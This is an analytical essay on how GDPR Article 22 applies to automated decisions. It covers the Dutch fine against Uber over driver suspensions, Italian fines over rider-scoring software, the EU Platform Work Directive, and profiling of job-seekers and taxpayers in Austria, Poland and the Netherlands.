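Uber can hardly argue that suspensions for low ratings are too urgent to wait for a human decision. A driver's average rating falls gradually over many rides, so Uber can usually assign the case to an employee before the rating reaches the threshold. Letting a driver who has completed 2,000 rides work one more day would hardly change the risk to passengers. Explicit consent would not do much to justify automated suspension either, because a driver who has to agree to it before he can work has no real choice.

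### The breach of Article 13

The AP also found that Uber breached Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about its automated decisions. That article applies because Uber collects the data from the drivers themselves when they register and drive.

AP spokesman Mark Schenkel told Newman (2026, *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver-account deactivations*) that drivers had received too little information about the reasons for deactivations to understand or challenge them properly. Article 13 mainly concerns what people are told beforehand, but that information also affects whether they can challenge a decision later. If Uber told new drivers that its software suspends anyone whose average over the last 500 rides falls below a stated figure, a suspended driver could check his average and dispute unfair reviews. If he had read only that Uber may act against "poor quality",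 he would not know which reviews counted, even if he promptly received a notice about low ratings.

Telling people about a breach of Article 22 does not remedy it. If Uber had fully described its automatic suspensions, it would have avoided the finding under Article 13, but it would still have needed an exception under Article 22 for the suspensions.

### How the AP arrived at the amount

The AP based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, which it put at about €44.5 billion. The legal maximum of 4% was therefore about €1.78 billion. The fine is about 1.85% of turnover and 46% of the maximum, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. The published summary does not show how the fine is divided between Articles 22 and 13, or which factors led the AP to this percentage.

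The amount is the second highest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland's authority imposed on Meta in 2023 for transferring Facebook users' data to the United States. It equals about 72% of all GDPR fines that national authorities imposed across the European Economic Area in 2025.

Uber's turnover was higher in 2025 than in the years when the suspensions took place, so the company pays more than it would have if the AP had decided the case in 2022. This is because the GDPR bases the maximum fine on turnover in the preceding financial year, so that fines are effective against a company as it is now. When an investigation takes years, a company that stops a practice and then grows faces a higher maximum than one that stops and shrinks, although neither change is related to the harm to drivers. The AP can adjust for this within the maximum, but outsiders would need the full calculation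 to tell whether it did.

### Uber's defence

Uber called the decision wrong and the fine disproportionate. In a statement quoted in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026), it said that the AP had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". The AP agrees that Uber has stopped the violations. Stopping them is relevant to the size of a fine and to whether the AP needs to order changes, but it is not a defence to a finding that violations took place from 2018 to 2022.

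Uber also said that it uses human reviews and strong safeguards, and that drivers can appeal against its decisions. The statement is in the present tense, so it is compatible with the AP's finding that software used to decide alone. Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said that a human should have looked at these decisions first. An appeal helps a wrongly suspended driver, but he earns nothing from Uber while he waits. PersonalData.IO, which helped the complainants, says in *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026) that Uber deactivated drivers without any opportunity to appeal, but it gives no figures on how many drivers tried to appeal.

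Uber told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, which bears on whether their effect on drivers was significant. A ten-minute block while the app checks a driver's identity would probably not be significant, and if nearly all suspensions had been like that, the AP's case would be much weaker. The AP answered that blocked drivers cannot make rides or earn money. "From one moment to the next they no longer had any income," Verdier said. Neither side has published figures on how long the suspensions lasted, and the appeal may depend partly on them. A driver who normally takes €200 on a Saturday and loses the whole day has a good claim that the effect is significant, even if Uber restores the account on Sunday.

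The sharpest factual dispute is over whether software permanently deactivated drivers for low ratings. The AP says it sometimes did, but Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reported instead that Uber no longer deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which suggests that it once did. Both reports paraphrase the company, so the difference could come from the journalists' wording. Uber could resolve the dispute with records of who reviewed each case before the account closed, and its appeal on this point is likely to depend on whether it kept them.

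Uber's main argument about proportionality is that the practice affected few people. It says that 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year of the period from 2018 to 2022 and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, so it is misleading to divide the fine by 126, which gives about €6.5 million per driver. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* notes that the AP has not published a total for the drivers affected, which makes it hard to judge whether the number was small.

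The low number also makes it hard for Uber to argue that human review was impractical. At an hour per case, one employee could have reviewed the year's 126 permanent deactivations in little more than three weeks. If Uber did review them all, as it says, it should be able to produce a file for each case.

Uber has appealed, and there was no final judicial decision as of 8 October 2026, according to the EDPB's summary of that date. Uber is also still contesting the fines of 2023 and 2024, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals* (Vimal, 2026). The appeal could reduce the fine without overturning the finding on Article 22, because the number of drivers and the length of the suspensions affect both the gravity of the breach and the size of the fine.

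None of the fine goes to the drivers. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, the founder of the association PersonalData.IO, told Reuters that it was preparing a class action to seek compensation for them. To prove his loss, a driver whom Uber suspended for a week can compare his earnings that week with his usual earnings.

### What would prove a real review

The court of appeal did not set out a complete test for human review, but its objections to Uber's evidence indicate what a platform should be able to show. Its first objection was that Uber named the reviewers' team and city without establishing what they knew about fraud or about driving for Uber. Adding a second employee does not help much if neither can tell a faked trip from a diversion around roadworks. Training records and job descriptions could show what the reviewers know without revealing their names.

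Reviewers also need more information than the software's conclusion. If their screen shows only "fraud risk: high", they cannot check whether that is right. They need to see the trips that triggered the alert and have a way to find an innocent explanation, which will often mean asking the driver. Internal protocols can help reviewers treat drivers consistently, but if a protocol requires them to deactivate anyone above a certain score, the score is decisive again.

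Uber's unanimity rule suggests that the Krakow employees had formal authority to reject a fraud signal. The court still found the review largely symbolic, so formal authority alone is not enough. In its general guidance, the AP likewise expects human reviewers to use their power to overrule an algorithm when a case warrants it. The best evidence of meaningful review would be cases in which employees cleared drivers whom the software had flagged.

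Records make it possible to check all of this later. Suppose the software flags a driver in Lyon for nine detours in one week. Uber leaves his account open while an investigator reviews the trips, and she finds that seven of the detours avoided a closed tunnel. She asks the driver about the other two, and he sends her a passenger's message asking him to stop at a pharmacy. She clears him and records what she examined, what he told her and why she disagreed with the software. If she had found that he invented the closure and the message, a similar record would support a decision to deactivate him.

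A single file shows what happened to one driver, and a company could choose its best one for the judges. Figures for the whole team would make it harder to select evidence this way. For example, the company could report that the team received 1,000 fraud signals in a year, cleared 150 drivers and contacted 600 before deciding. The court of appeal found that numbers of this kind were missing. The override rate, here 15%, would not show on its own how careful the reviews were, as with the clerks at the invented bank, so judges would still want to see some files in which the team agreed with the software.

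The record also has to include the time the account closed. If the software had blocked the driver in Lyon on Monday and the investigator had cleared him on Wednesday, her file would be strong evidence of a proper review, but it would also prove that software alone had suspended him for two days.

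## Delivery riders: the Italian fines and the Platform Work Directive

A delivery company can cut a rider's income by giving the busiest shifts to other people, without closing the rider's account. The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, has fined two companies over software that did this. It fined Foodinho, which runs the Spanish platform Glovo in Italy, €2.6 million in June 2021 and €5 million in November 2024, and Deliveroo Italy €2.5 million in July 2021. Each fine also covered many other breaches, such as vague privacy notices and keeping data for too long, so the amounts do not show how large a fine for breaching Article 22 alone would be.

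### How the scores worked

Foodinho divided the week into slots and limited the number of riders in each. According to Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021), riders with a higher "excellence score" saw the booking calendar earlier than the others. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) reports that, by the time of the second investigation, the company had changed the components of the score and was weighting them differently in each city.

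| Input | Weight in 2019 | Weight in Florence, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders delivered | 10% | 45% |
| Customer ratings | 15% | 33% |
| Work in high-demand hours | 35% | 17% |
| Booked slots the rider missed | Part of "productivity" | 5% |
| "Productivity" | 35% | Not used |
| Ratings by shops and restaurants | 5% | Not used |

"Productivity" rewarded riders for checking in at the start of a slot and for accepting an order within 30 seconds. In the 2019 version, ratings could lower the score but not raise it.

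The later version covered a rider's last 28 days on the platform and gave recent work more weight. It also compared riders with the others in their city. If the city's results ranged from 4 to 5, the software rescaled them to run from 0 to 5. A rider with 4.2 would then get 1 and a rider with 4.8 would get 4, although customers might hardly notice a difference between them.

High-demand hours were usually three hours at dinner time on Saturday and three on Sunday. In Florence, working them counted for 17% of a score with a maximum of 5. A rider whose health kept him from working weekend evenings lost up to 0.85 points, before the software rescaled the total. He would probably also lose points under "orders delivered", because those were the busiest hours.

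Deliveroo used two measures to decide how early riders could book sessions, according to Garante Privacy's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Deliveroo Italy s.r.l* (2021). "Reliability" meant turning up for booked sessions or cancelling before they began, and "availability" meant working between 7pm and 9pm from Friday to Sunday. Every Monday, the riders with the best figures could book from 11am, the next group from 3pm and the rest from 5pm. Deliveroo said it abandoned this system in November 2020.

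Within a shift, other software assigned the individual orders. Foodinho's, called Jarvis, and Deliveroo's, called Frank, both used the rider's location and type of vehicle. A later version of Foodinho's software also used the remaining battery on the rider's phone.

### Why losing a shift is a significant effect

Deliveroo argued that its booking system caused riders at most minor inconvenience, since it only limited their chance of getting their preferred times and areas. The Garante rejected this because places were limited, and each rider who booked early left fewer for those who came later. Some riders therefore got work and others were denied it on the basis of the statistics.

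Foodinho said that its riders could book slots freely, but its own records showed that many slots were completely full, including some every day in Rome and Milan. The company had also explained that it penalised missed slots because an absent rider harmed colleagues who could have booked the place. The Garante pointed out that this reasoning makes sense only if there are fewer places than riders who want them.

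This is good evidence that the score affected access to work, but the Garante did not calculate how much money anyone lost. The finding is strongest for cities where slots filled up, because in a town where places remained open all week, a low score might mean only that a rider booked a few hours later. In 2019 Foodinho also left some places open regardless of score, but it never said how many, and the Garante did not think this changed the system much.

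Both companies also disputed that software alone made the decisions. Foodinho said its staff set the parameters, but the Garante considered this irrelevant. The other company cited an expert report that found 198 manual changes across Italy in seven days. Those changes corrected scores or adjusted the number of places, but did not show that a person had originally assigned the scores. They were also very few for a company with thousands of riders at work.

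Deliveroo added that its British parent company controlled the profiling. The Garante held the Italian company responsible as well, because it collected the riders' data, used the platform to run its deliveries and could change how the system worked in Italy.

### Blocked accounts and a flawed expert report

The second Foodinho investigation began after the death of Sebastian Galassi, who had a road accident in Florence in October 2022 while making a delivery for the company. Foodinho then sent a message to his account saying that the account had been deactivated. The company said an employee had closed the account by hand to stop anyone else using it, and that the system had sent a standard message by mistake.

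The inspectors found that in 2022, when Foodinho had 36,545 active riders, it blocked accounts 53,861 times and deactivated 6,369 accounts. Software imposed the blocks when, for example, a rider held too much of the customers' cash, had an expired document or had not completed compulsory training. Staff checked the rider's documents only afterwards, when deciding whether to lift the block. As with Uber's temporary suspensions, this later check did not make the original decision a human one.

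Before an account was deactivated, the rider received an email about suspected misuse and had six days to reply, during which the account stayed suspended. If the rider replied, the operations team considered the reply. If not, a second email ended the relationship. Foodinho called its staff's part in this a "manual check".

The Garante found no evidence that the check was meaningful. For some of the listed grounds, it could not see what an employee could decide. For example, if the system recorded two slots on different days as booked less than a second apart, it treated this as a sign that the rider was using a bot. An employee could still ask whether the recorded times were accurate, but Foodinho did not show that anyone did.

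The company's expert report had argued that there were few enough deactivations for people to have handled them. It counted 3,768 between March and late December 2022, but the inspectors' figures gave a daily rate almost 40% higher, and the same staff also had to deal with the blocks. More fundamentally, the database search behind the report selected only records that contained an operator's email address, so it could not have found an account that the software had closed by itself.

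Even a low workload would have been weak evidence, since it would show only that staff had time to review cases properly. The Garante's objections resemble those of the Amsterdam court of appeal in the Uber case, but the Garante could test the claim against the company's own data.

### What the Garante ordered, and the courts

In all three decisions the Garante accepted that the contract exception applied and did not prohibit the scores, but it found a breach of Article 22(3) because the companies had not provided the required safeguards. Foodinho said riders could use its chat, email and help desks. But according to Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA’s order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*, the company did not appear to have suitable measures for human intervention, for riders to give their views or for contesting a decision. Riders also could not link a bad rating to a particular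 order, which made the rating very hard to dispute.

The Garante spent little time on whether the scores were necessary for the contract. As with Uber's rides, necessity is easier to argue for assigning orders than for ranking riders days before a shift. Deliveroo kept delivering food in Italy after it dropped its ranking, which suggests that a ranking is not necessary.

In 2021 both companies had 60 days to introduce the missing safeguards. They also had to start checking within that time that their algorithms were accurate, and to prevent customer ratings from having discriminatory effects. The 2024 decision found that Foodinho had made no significant change since then, which counted as an aggravating factor. It repeated the order and also required Foodinho to train its reviewers and leave them free to ignore the algorithm's output, so that they would not follow it automatically.

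Foodinho challenged the 2021 fine, and a Milan court annulled it as excessive. In September 2023 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, set that ruling aside, holding that a small turnover does not lower the €20 million maximum.

Labour courts have examined the scores in separate cases. A Bologna court ruled against Deliveroo's booking system on 31 December 2020. According to Nardocci (2021), this was the first time a national court had found such a system discriminatory. In November 2023 a Palermo court found three of Foodinho's four criteria discriminatory (orders delivered, high-demand hours and missed slots) and ordered the company to remove their effects. A Turin court held in March 2024 that the score produced automated decisions with a significant effect on riders. The Palermo ruling gives riders a protection that Article 22(3) does not, because a human who reviews a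 score can correctly apply criteria that are discriminatory.

### The Platform Work Directive

Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) notes that the EU published Directive (EU) 2024/2831 on platform work two days before the Garante's second decision against Foodinho. The directive is best known for making it easier for platform workers to prove that they are employees, but its rules on algorithms also protect self-employed workers.

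Article 2 of the Platform Work Directive defines automated decision-making systems as those that "take or support" decisions with a significant effect on people doing platform work. It names access to assignments, earnings and the suspension of accounts as examples, so riders no longer have to argue that the allocation of work affects them significantly. Article 9 requires platforms to tell people about these systems by their first working day.

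Article 10, on human oversight, requires platforms to evaluate at least every two years how individual decisions taken or supported by the systems affect people, and to involve workers' representatives. Platforms must have enough staff for this, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and may not dismiss or punish those staff for doing so. If the evaluation shows a high risk of discrimination, or shows that someone's rights were breached, the platform must take steps such as changing the system or switching it off.

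Article 10(5), the strictest rule, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's account or contract, or any other equally harmful decision. The directive makes no exception for consent, contractual necessity or urgency.

Article 11 gives people an explanation of any decision that a system made or supported, and a contact person to discuss it with. For the most serious decisions, including suspension and refusal to pay, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the person asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a precise written reply. The platform must correct a decision that infringed the person's rights, or pay compensation if correction is impossible.

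| | Article 22 of the GDPR | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the rights | Anyone | People doing platform work, including the self-employed |
| Decisions covered | Solely automated, with a significant effect | Significant decisions that software takes or supports |
| Allocation of work by software | Allowed under an exception | Allowed, with oversight, explanation and review |
| Suspension by software alone | Allowed under an exception | Prohibited |
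| Reasons | On request, under Article 15 | On request; in writing by the day a serious decision takes effect |
| Time limit for answering a request for review | One month, extendable to three | Two weeks |
| Reviewer's competence and authority | Not in the text; guidance requires both | Required for oversight staff and contact persons |
| Regular evaluation | Not in the article | At least every two years |

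The words "or support" in the directive make the biggest difference. Suppose a platform's software recommends suspending a rider and a clerk approves the recommendation after ten seconds. Under Article 22, the rider would have to show that the clerk's part was only symbolic. Under the directive, the rider gets written reasons and a review either way, so the platform gains much less by adding the clerk.

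Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive requires a human to take the decision but does not define how much that person must do. A platform could therefore still have a clerk approve decisions and claim that ten seconds on each is enough. Courts would then have to decide how much human involvement is required, as they do under Article 22.

### The platforms' objections

Platforms can object that human decisions are too slow when an account is being misused. Foodinho told the Garante that some riders' accounts ended up with other people and that it wanted to deter labour exploitation. Under the directive, the solution is for the platform to have somebody on duty, which is expensive for a small company but realistic for a large one.

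Foodinho's own figures show 53,861 blocks in 2022, about 148 a day. If an employee took 15 minutes to decide each one and cost €34 an hour, as the Bundestag committee assumed for credit scores, deciding them all would take about eight full-time employees and cost about €458,000 a year. Many would take far less time, because an employee can check the date on an identity card in a minute.

A better objection is that a human adds little to a check as simple as whether a card has expired. But an employee might notice that the rider uploaded a new one yesterday, or let him finish his shift first. Platforms could also reduce the number of decisions by sending reminders before a document expires.

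The allocation of work may be harder to explain. A rider could in principle ask, for each of dozens of orders, why the software offered it to someone else. A platform can reasonably answer such requests with a standard explanation and the rider's own distances and times, but knowing how the score affected her shifts would be more useful to her.

### Transposition in December 2026

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. The Commission can open proceedings against those that missed the deadline. For the Consumer Credit Directive, it did so about two months after the deadline. At the same pace, it would send the first letters in early February 2027.

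As with the Consumer Credit Directive, a rider in a country that has not transposed the Platform Work Directive's rules generally cannot invoke them against a private company. Article 22 and existing national rules still apply. Italian law, for example, has required employers and platforms to give workers information about automated systems since August 2022. It also forbids platforms to exclude riders or reduce their work for turning down an order. The Garante found in 2024 that Foodinho had broken both rules.

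## Public authorities: scored job-seekers in Austria and selected taxpayers in the Netherlands

A public authority that wants software to decide alone will usually need the exception in Article 22(2)(b), which covers decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A lender or a delivery company can argue that automated decisions are necessary for a contract, but a tax office has no contract with taxpayers. Consent is also a weak basis, because someone who depends on an employment office for help is hardly free to refuse. Authorities without an authorising law tend to argue that Article 22 does not apply because an official makes the real decision.

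### How the Austrian system sorted job-seekers

The Austrian employment service, the AMS, began developing a system called AMAS in 2016 to estimate people's chances of finding work. The AMS planned to require all its advisers to use the system from January 2021. According to a judgment of the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), the country's highest administrative court, the software calculated how likely a person was to work a certain number of days within a certain period. It used ten kinds of data: age group, sex, nationality group, education, health impairments, care duties, occupational group, previous career, the regional job market and how long the AMS had been handling the case.

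*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech, Fischer and colleagues, 2020) describes two forecasts that put each job-seeker into one of three groups. One estimated the chance of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months, and the other the chance of at least 180 days in the next two years. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* explains how a person's group affected the support on offer.

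| Predicted chances | Forecast | Support |
|---|---|---|
| High | Above 66% for the next seven months | Quick placement in a job |
| Medium | Everyone else | Intensive support, with access to all services |
| Low | Below 25% for the next two years | 90–95% of measures, but no expensive specialised training |

Suppose two unemployed women want the same €8,000 course. The software gives one a 30% chance of work over two years and the other a 20% chance. If their advisers don't change the groups these scores put them in, the first woman can apply for the course and the second cannot, though she still has access to nearly everything else the AMS offers.

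The forecasts used crude information. The software distinguished only three levels of education, and it ignored motivation, debts, addiction and housing. Allhutter and colleagues also found that a published version of the model lowered women's scores, and lowered them further for women with care duties. The AMS expected its advisers to make up for what the software left out. They had to discuss the result with the job-seeker before choosing the group, and to record any disagreement in the support agreement.

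### The ban and its first reversal

In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the AMS from using AMAS as of January 2021 unless it had a suitable legal basis by then. The law on the employment service described the AMS's tasks but did not mention profiling, which in the authority's view created new information about people. The authority also thought that AMAS made automated decisions under Article 22. Internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but the authority did not consider them binding on the AMS or open to outside review. It also feared that advisers with less time for each interview would routinely adopt the score.

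The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. It found that the guidelines did bind AMS staff and clearly left the final decision to the advisers. The court treated whether advisers would follow the guidelines as a separate question about how the AMS enforced its own rules, which the case did not cover.

This reasoning has the same weakness as the Amsterdam district court's first Uber ruling, because it treats a description of a procedure as proof of what people do. The AMS had been running a pilot since late 2018, so the Austrian court could have asked how often its advisers had disagreed with the software.

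### The Verwaltungsgerichtshof applies SCHUFA

The data protection authority appealed. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for the Court of Justice to decide the SCHUFA case and ruled two weeks later, on 21 December 2023. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) discuss the two cases together in *Automated Administrative Decisions*.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that calculating a job-seeker's chances is itself an automated decision if the result is decisive for which group the job-seeker is placed in, and if that placement has a legal or similarly significant effect. It based this on the "draws strongly" standard in SCHUFA. The calculation could count as a decision even though advisers made the final choice, since a bank had also made the final decision on OQ's loan. Instructions and training might show that the placement did not depend exclusively on the software, but the court pointed out that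 the score could still be decisive.

The judgment therefore makes it harder for an authority to rely on human involvement. An adviser might interview every job-seeker for half an hour, ask about debts and motivation, and still confirm the group assigned by the software in 97 of 100 cases because she rarely hears anything that seems to outweigh the score. She considers other factors and has the authority to disagree, which would normally count as meaningful human involvement. But if the score is decisive, producing it can be a solely automated decision.

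A good argument against extending SCHUFA this far is that the Court of Justice wanted to close a gap in protection that arises when one company calculates a score and another uses it, whereas the AMS does both. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof did not discuss this difference. If AMS advisers merely approved the software's results, Article 22 would apply even without SCHUFA, so the extension matters mainly for advisers like the one in the example, who do their job properly and usually agree with the software.

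The Verwaltungsgerichtshof also did not decide whether the AMAS score was decisive. The lower court had not established which other factors advisers considered or how much weight they gave them, so the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set aside the lower court's ruling and told it to hold a hearing.

### The second ruling in favour of the AMS

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS, after looking at the advisers' role in more detail. It found that a personal interview always came before the assessment, and that advisers were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the score in each individual case. They could see an explanation of each result and ask a specialist in their office to check its plausibility. The software could not overwrite an adviser's correction. The AMS also monitored corrections so that it could step in if an adviser simply accepted the results,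 and each office had an ombudsman for complaints.

These safeguards are better than those of most organisations in the earlier cases. An adviser who has met the job-seeker is likely to know things the software does not take into account, whereas the Uber drivers complained that nobody on the company's team in Krakow had spoken to them.

There is less evidence of what advisers did with the scores. The data protection authority cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations. According to PPC Land, the court replied that there were "no indications" that advisers would treat the score as decisive despite the guidelines and controls. The monitoring should have made it possible to count how often advisers corrected the scores, which would have been more informative than the guidelines. The AMS had also never introduced the compulsory use it planned for 2021, so the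 court was mostly judging the system's design rather than its use in practice. If the AMS now made the system compulsory and advisers changed the assigned group for one job-seeker in 200, an applicant would have a strong argument that the court's prediction had been wrong.

According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, but the authority could still bring an extraordinary one.

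### Polish clerks and their override rate

Poland put a similar system into general use in 2014. Software gave each unemployed person one of three profiles, using registration data and answers to a questionnaire, and the profile determined which kinds of help an employment office could offer. Clerks could change the profile but did so in 0.58% of cases, according to labour ministry figures cited in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), a report for the digital rights group Panoptykon.

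The figure comes from the system's early operation and covers all profiles, including favourable ones that nobody had a reason to change. But even if every change concerned someone in the least favourable profile, and a third of all people had that profile, clerks would have changed fewer than 2% of those results. By the standard in SCHUFA, the software's result was decisive in "almost all cases".

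The rate is weaker evidence of how carefully the clerks worked. They asked the questions and entered the answers, so a clerk who expected an unfair profile could influence it beforehand by entering a different answer, and the statistics would not record this as a change. Clerks might also have agreed with many of the profiles, although agreement in 99.4% of cases would be surprising for a short questionnaire about people's motivation and circumstances.

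On 6 June 2018, twelve days after the GDPR began to apply, the Polish Constitutional Tribunal ruled on the system in a case brought by the country's human rights commissioner. It held that parliament had to specify in a statute which data the offices could use for profiling, rather than leave this to a ministerial regulation. The Tribunal based its ruling on the Polish constitution and did not address how much a clerk must do. The government abandoned the profiling in 2019, so no court had to decide whether a 0.58% override rate was compatible with Article 22.

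### Dutch tax returns picked for a human check

In the Netherlands the dispute is about software that selects taxpayers for an official to look at. The tax office's computers apply selection rules to every income tax return. A rule might pick out first-time home-owners because they often make mistakes. If no rule matches, the software issues the tax assessment from the return. If a rule matches, the return goes to an official, who may ask questions, check the whole return and correct it.

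On 12 March 2024 the state advocate, the Dutch government's legal adviser, gave an opinion on selection tools for tax returns and benefit applications. It raised enough doubt about the tools' legality to prompt a request in parliament for a list of all government algorithms that might be unlawful. *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP) aan de Minister en Staatssecretaris* (Van Nispen, Van Marum and Struycken, 2025), an MP's written questions with answers from two state secretaries, gives this background. In April 2024 the state secretary for taxation asked the Dutch data protection authority, the AP, whether the automated handling of tax returns needed additional legislation.

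The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) replied in October with its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). It interpreted "decision" as broadly as the Court of Justice had, to include any choice by a computer system that has consequences for an individual. Selecting a tax return for a check is therefore a decision, and so is not selecting it. Both are usually based on profiling. If software marks 1% of applications as risky, it has also profiled the other 99% by treating them as low-risk.

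No human takes part in the selection, so the only remaining question is whether it meets the third condition of Article 22, a legal or similarly significant effect. The selection does not change the person's legal position, and the AP also thought that a normal check does not affect anyone significantly. A check takes up the taxpayer's time, delays the assessment and makes it more likely that the tax office will find a mistake, but people who file a tax return must expect that. The AP applied the same reasoning to a full audit of a self-employed person's accounts.

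The AP listed several situations in which the answer could be different:

- The selection alone leads to an intrusive step, such as an unannounced home visit.
- The authority automatically stores the result for other uses, or shares it with other bodies that may act on it.
- One selection causes others, so that the same person faces a full check year after year.
- A rule gives some groups a persistently and substantially higher chance of corrections and investigations.

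The AP referred to a 2020 judgment of the Hague district court on SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, when it discussed the effects of storing and repeating selections. The AP also considered what a type of decision could do to people, and did not require proof that such a decision had seriously harmed a particular person. This helps taxpayers, who often do not know why an official has contacted them.

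The AP's view of a single check is less convincing for a full audit. A freelancer who spends 20 hours answering questions about her accounts, when she could have been earning €50 an hour, loses €1,000. That is five times as much as a driver loses when Uber's software blocks him on a Saturday when he would have taken €200. An effect can be significant even if it is foreseeable, though the AP could reply that businesses know they may face an audit, while a driver does not expect to lose his work without warning. If the software picks the same freelancer five years in a row, she loses €5,000, and even the AP would probably find a significant effect.

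The AP applied its test in detail only to tax returns, where a late assessment rarely leaves anyone short of money. A delay in paying benefits can be more serious. If software selects an application for a €300 monthly rent allowance and the office withholds payment for three months while it checks, the applicant may be unable to pay the rent. The selection would have caused this before an official had reached any view.

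### Three outcomes for a taxpayer

When no rule matches a return, the software determines how much tax the person owes, which has a legal effect. The AP therefore treated the assessment as a solely automated decision that needs an exception. Article 40 of the Dutch act implementing the GDPR provides one for public authorities, but it excludes decisions based on profiling. The AP thought the assessment qualified for this exception, because profiling determined only whether an official would look at the return, and the software calculated the amount from the figures in it. This distinction is reasonable, since the software would have calculated the same tax without the selection rules.

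When a tax return matches a rule, an official checks whether the assumption behind the rule is true of this person. For example, the rule may be based on the assumption that first-time home-owners make mistakes, but the mortgage statement may show the official that this one has not. In the AP's view, the resulting assessment falls outside Article 22, provided the official understands how the rule works and how it influences the outcome. An official who sees only that the computer selected a return cannot judge whether the selection was justified.

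The person may also suffer the separate effects listed above. The AP told the tax office to change or abolish the rules that caused them, particularly where the effects recur. If the government needs to store or share risk profiles to fight fraud, it must pass a law specifically for that purpose.

The AP concluded that authorities could use automated risk selection without a specific law if they met five conditions. They must investigate and prevent discrimination beforehand, and check periodically that none has developed. The person selected may face consequences only after meaningful human involvement, and the selection must have no other significant effects. The person must also be able to find out about the selection by the time the final decision arrives. The authority may sometimes have to withhold details that would help people evade checks. The AP added that authorities cannot use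 rules whose criteria nobody can properly test, such as the weights in a neural network, because people could not challenge them effectively.

### Does the advice fit SCHUFA?

An opposition MP asked whether the AP had interpreted Article 22 less strictly than the Court of Justice. The government replied in March 2025 that it saw no sign of this (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid*, 2025). In SCHUFA, a human had made the final decision but had mainly followed the score. The AP also required the official's involvement to be meaningful, so the state secretary thought the two interpretations were consistent.

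The official's later involvement can keep the tax assessment outside Article 22, but the AP had itself classed the selection as an earlier decision, and no official took part in it. The selection fully determines whether a check takes place, so the check easily meets the "draws strongly" standard. The AP's conclusion therefore depends on the claim that a check is not a significant effect, which the AP gave no argument for in its letter.

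A better reason to distinguish the cases is that a tax official can verify whether a deduction is correct, whereas a bank cannot verify whether an applicant will repay, so a low score can take the place of the facts. If officials examine 5,000 selected returns and correct 1,500, selection has led to a higher bill 30% of the time, far from "almost all cases". Even if they corrected 4,900, that might only mean that the rule was good at finding errors, and each taxpayer could dispute the correction on the evidence. The comparison with SCHUFA is stronger where officials must judge something they cannot easily verify, such as whether two benefit claimants live as a couple, because a risk flag can then influence how they interpret ambiguous facts.

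### The criticism of the advice

In April 2025, writing in the Dutch law journal *Nederlands Juristenblad*, the legal scholar Fatma Çapkurt criticised the advice. According to the summary in the parliamentary answers, she found the five conditions hard to understand as an interpretation of Article 22, because they do not determine whether a decision is based solely on profiling. She also argued that the AP had overlooked the right to respect for private life. The European Convention on Human Rights, the EU Charter and the Dutch constitution allow the state to interfere with that right only on the basis of a law.

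The state secretaries largely accepted her first point. They explained that the conditions apply to risk selection that falls outside Article 22, which makes it unclear where the AP got some of them. On her second point, they agreed that interfering with private life requires a clear and foreseeable law, but said that the law that gives an authority its public task can also be the basis for processing the data. Çapkurt's objection remains strongest against a general law that doesn't let people foresee which data an authority will compare or whom it will single out.

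Van Nispen and colleagues also record that the government refused to produce the list of possibly unlawful algorithms, reasoning that it was no longer necessary because selection tools that meet the AP's conditions are not prohibited. As far as the state secretaries knew, authorities used risk selection only to decide whether to look into a case, and any consequences followed after meaningful human involvement. But the AP had not investigated whether this was true, and compiling the list would have been the obvious way to find out. The government instead promised an analysis of practical cases by a network of public bodies and more entries in its public register of algorithms.

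The refusal matters because a taxpayer cannot easily gather this evidence. The state secretaries agreed that, without transparency, a person cannot establish whether risk selection played a part in a decision. They were still exploring whether authorities could always tell people about it.

### What a national law must contain

If an authority's software makes decisions under Article 22, the authority needs a law that permits them. The Austrian judgment shows why a general power to use data is not enough. Section 25 of the employment service law, as published in JUSLINE's *§ 25 AMSG Datenverarbeitung*, allows the AMS to process listed types of personal data where this is essential to its statutory tasks. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof accepted this as a legal ground for processing under Article 6, and also for using health data, because getting people into work is a substantial public interest.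 For those purposes, the law had to describe the task clearly but did not have to mention AMAS or profiling.

Article 22(2)(b) also requires the law to permit the automated decision itself and to contain safeguards for the people affected. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof found no such provision in the employment service law. It did not decide whether the AMS could find a basis elsewhere. According to recital 41, a legal basis need not be an act of parliament, but it should be clear and precise, and people should be able to foresee how it will apply. A ministerial regulation might therefore satisfy the GDPR even where a national constitution requires a statute, as Poland's does.

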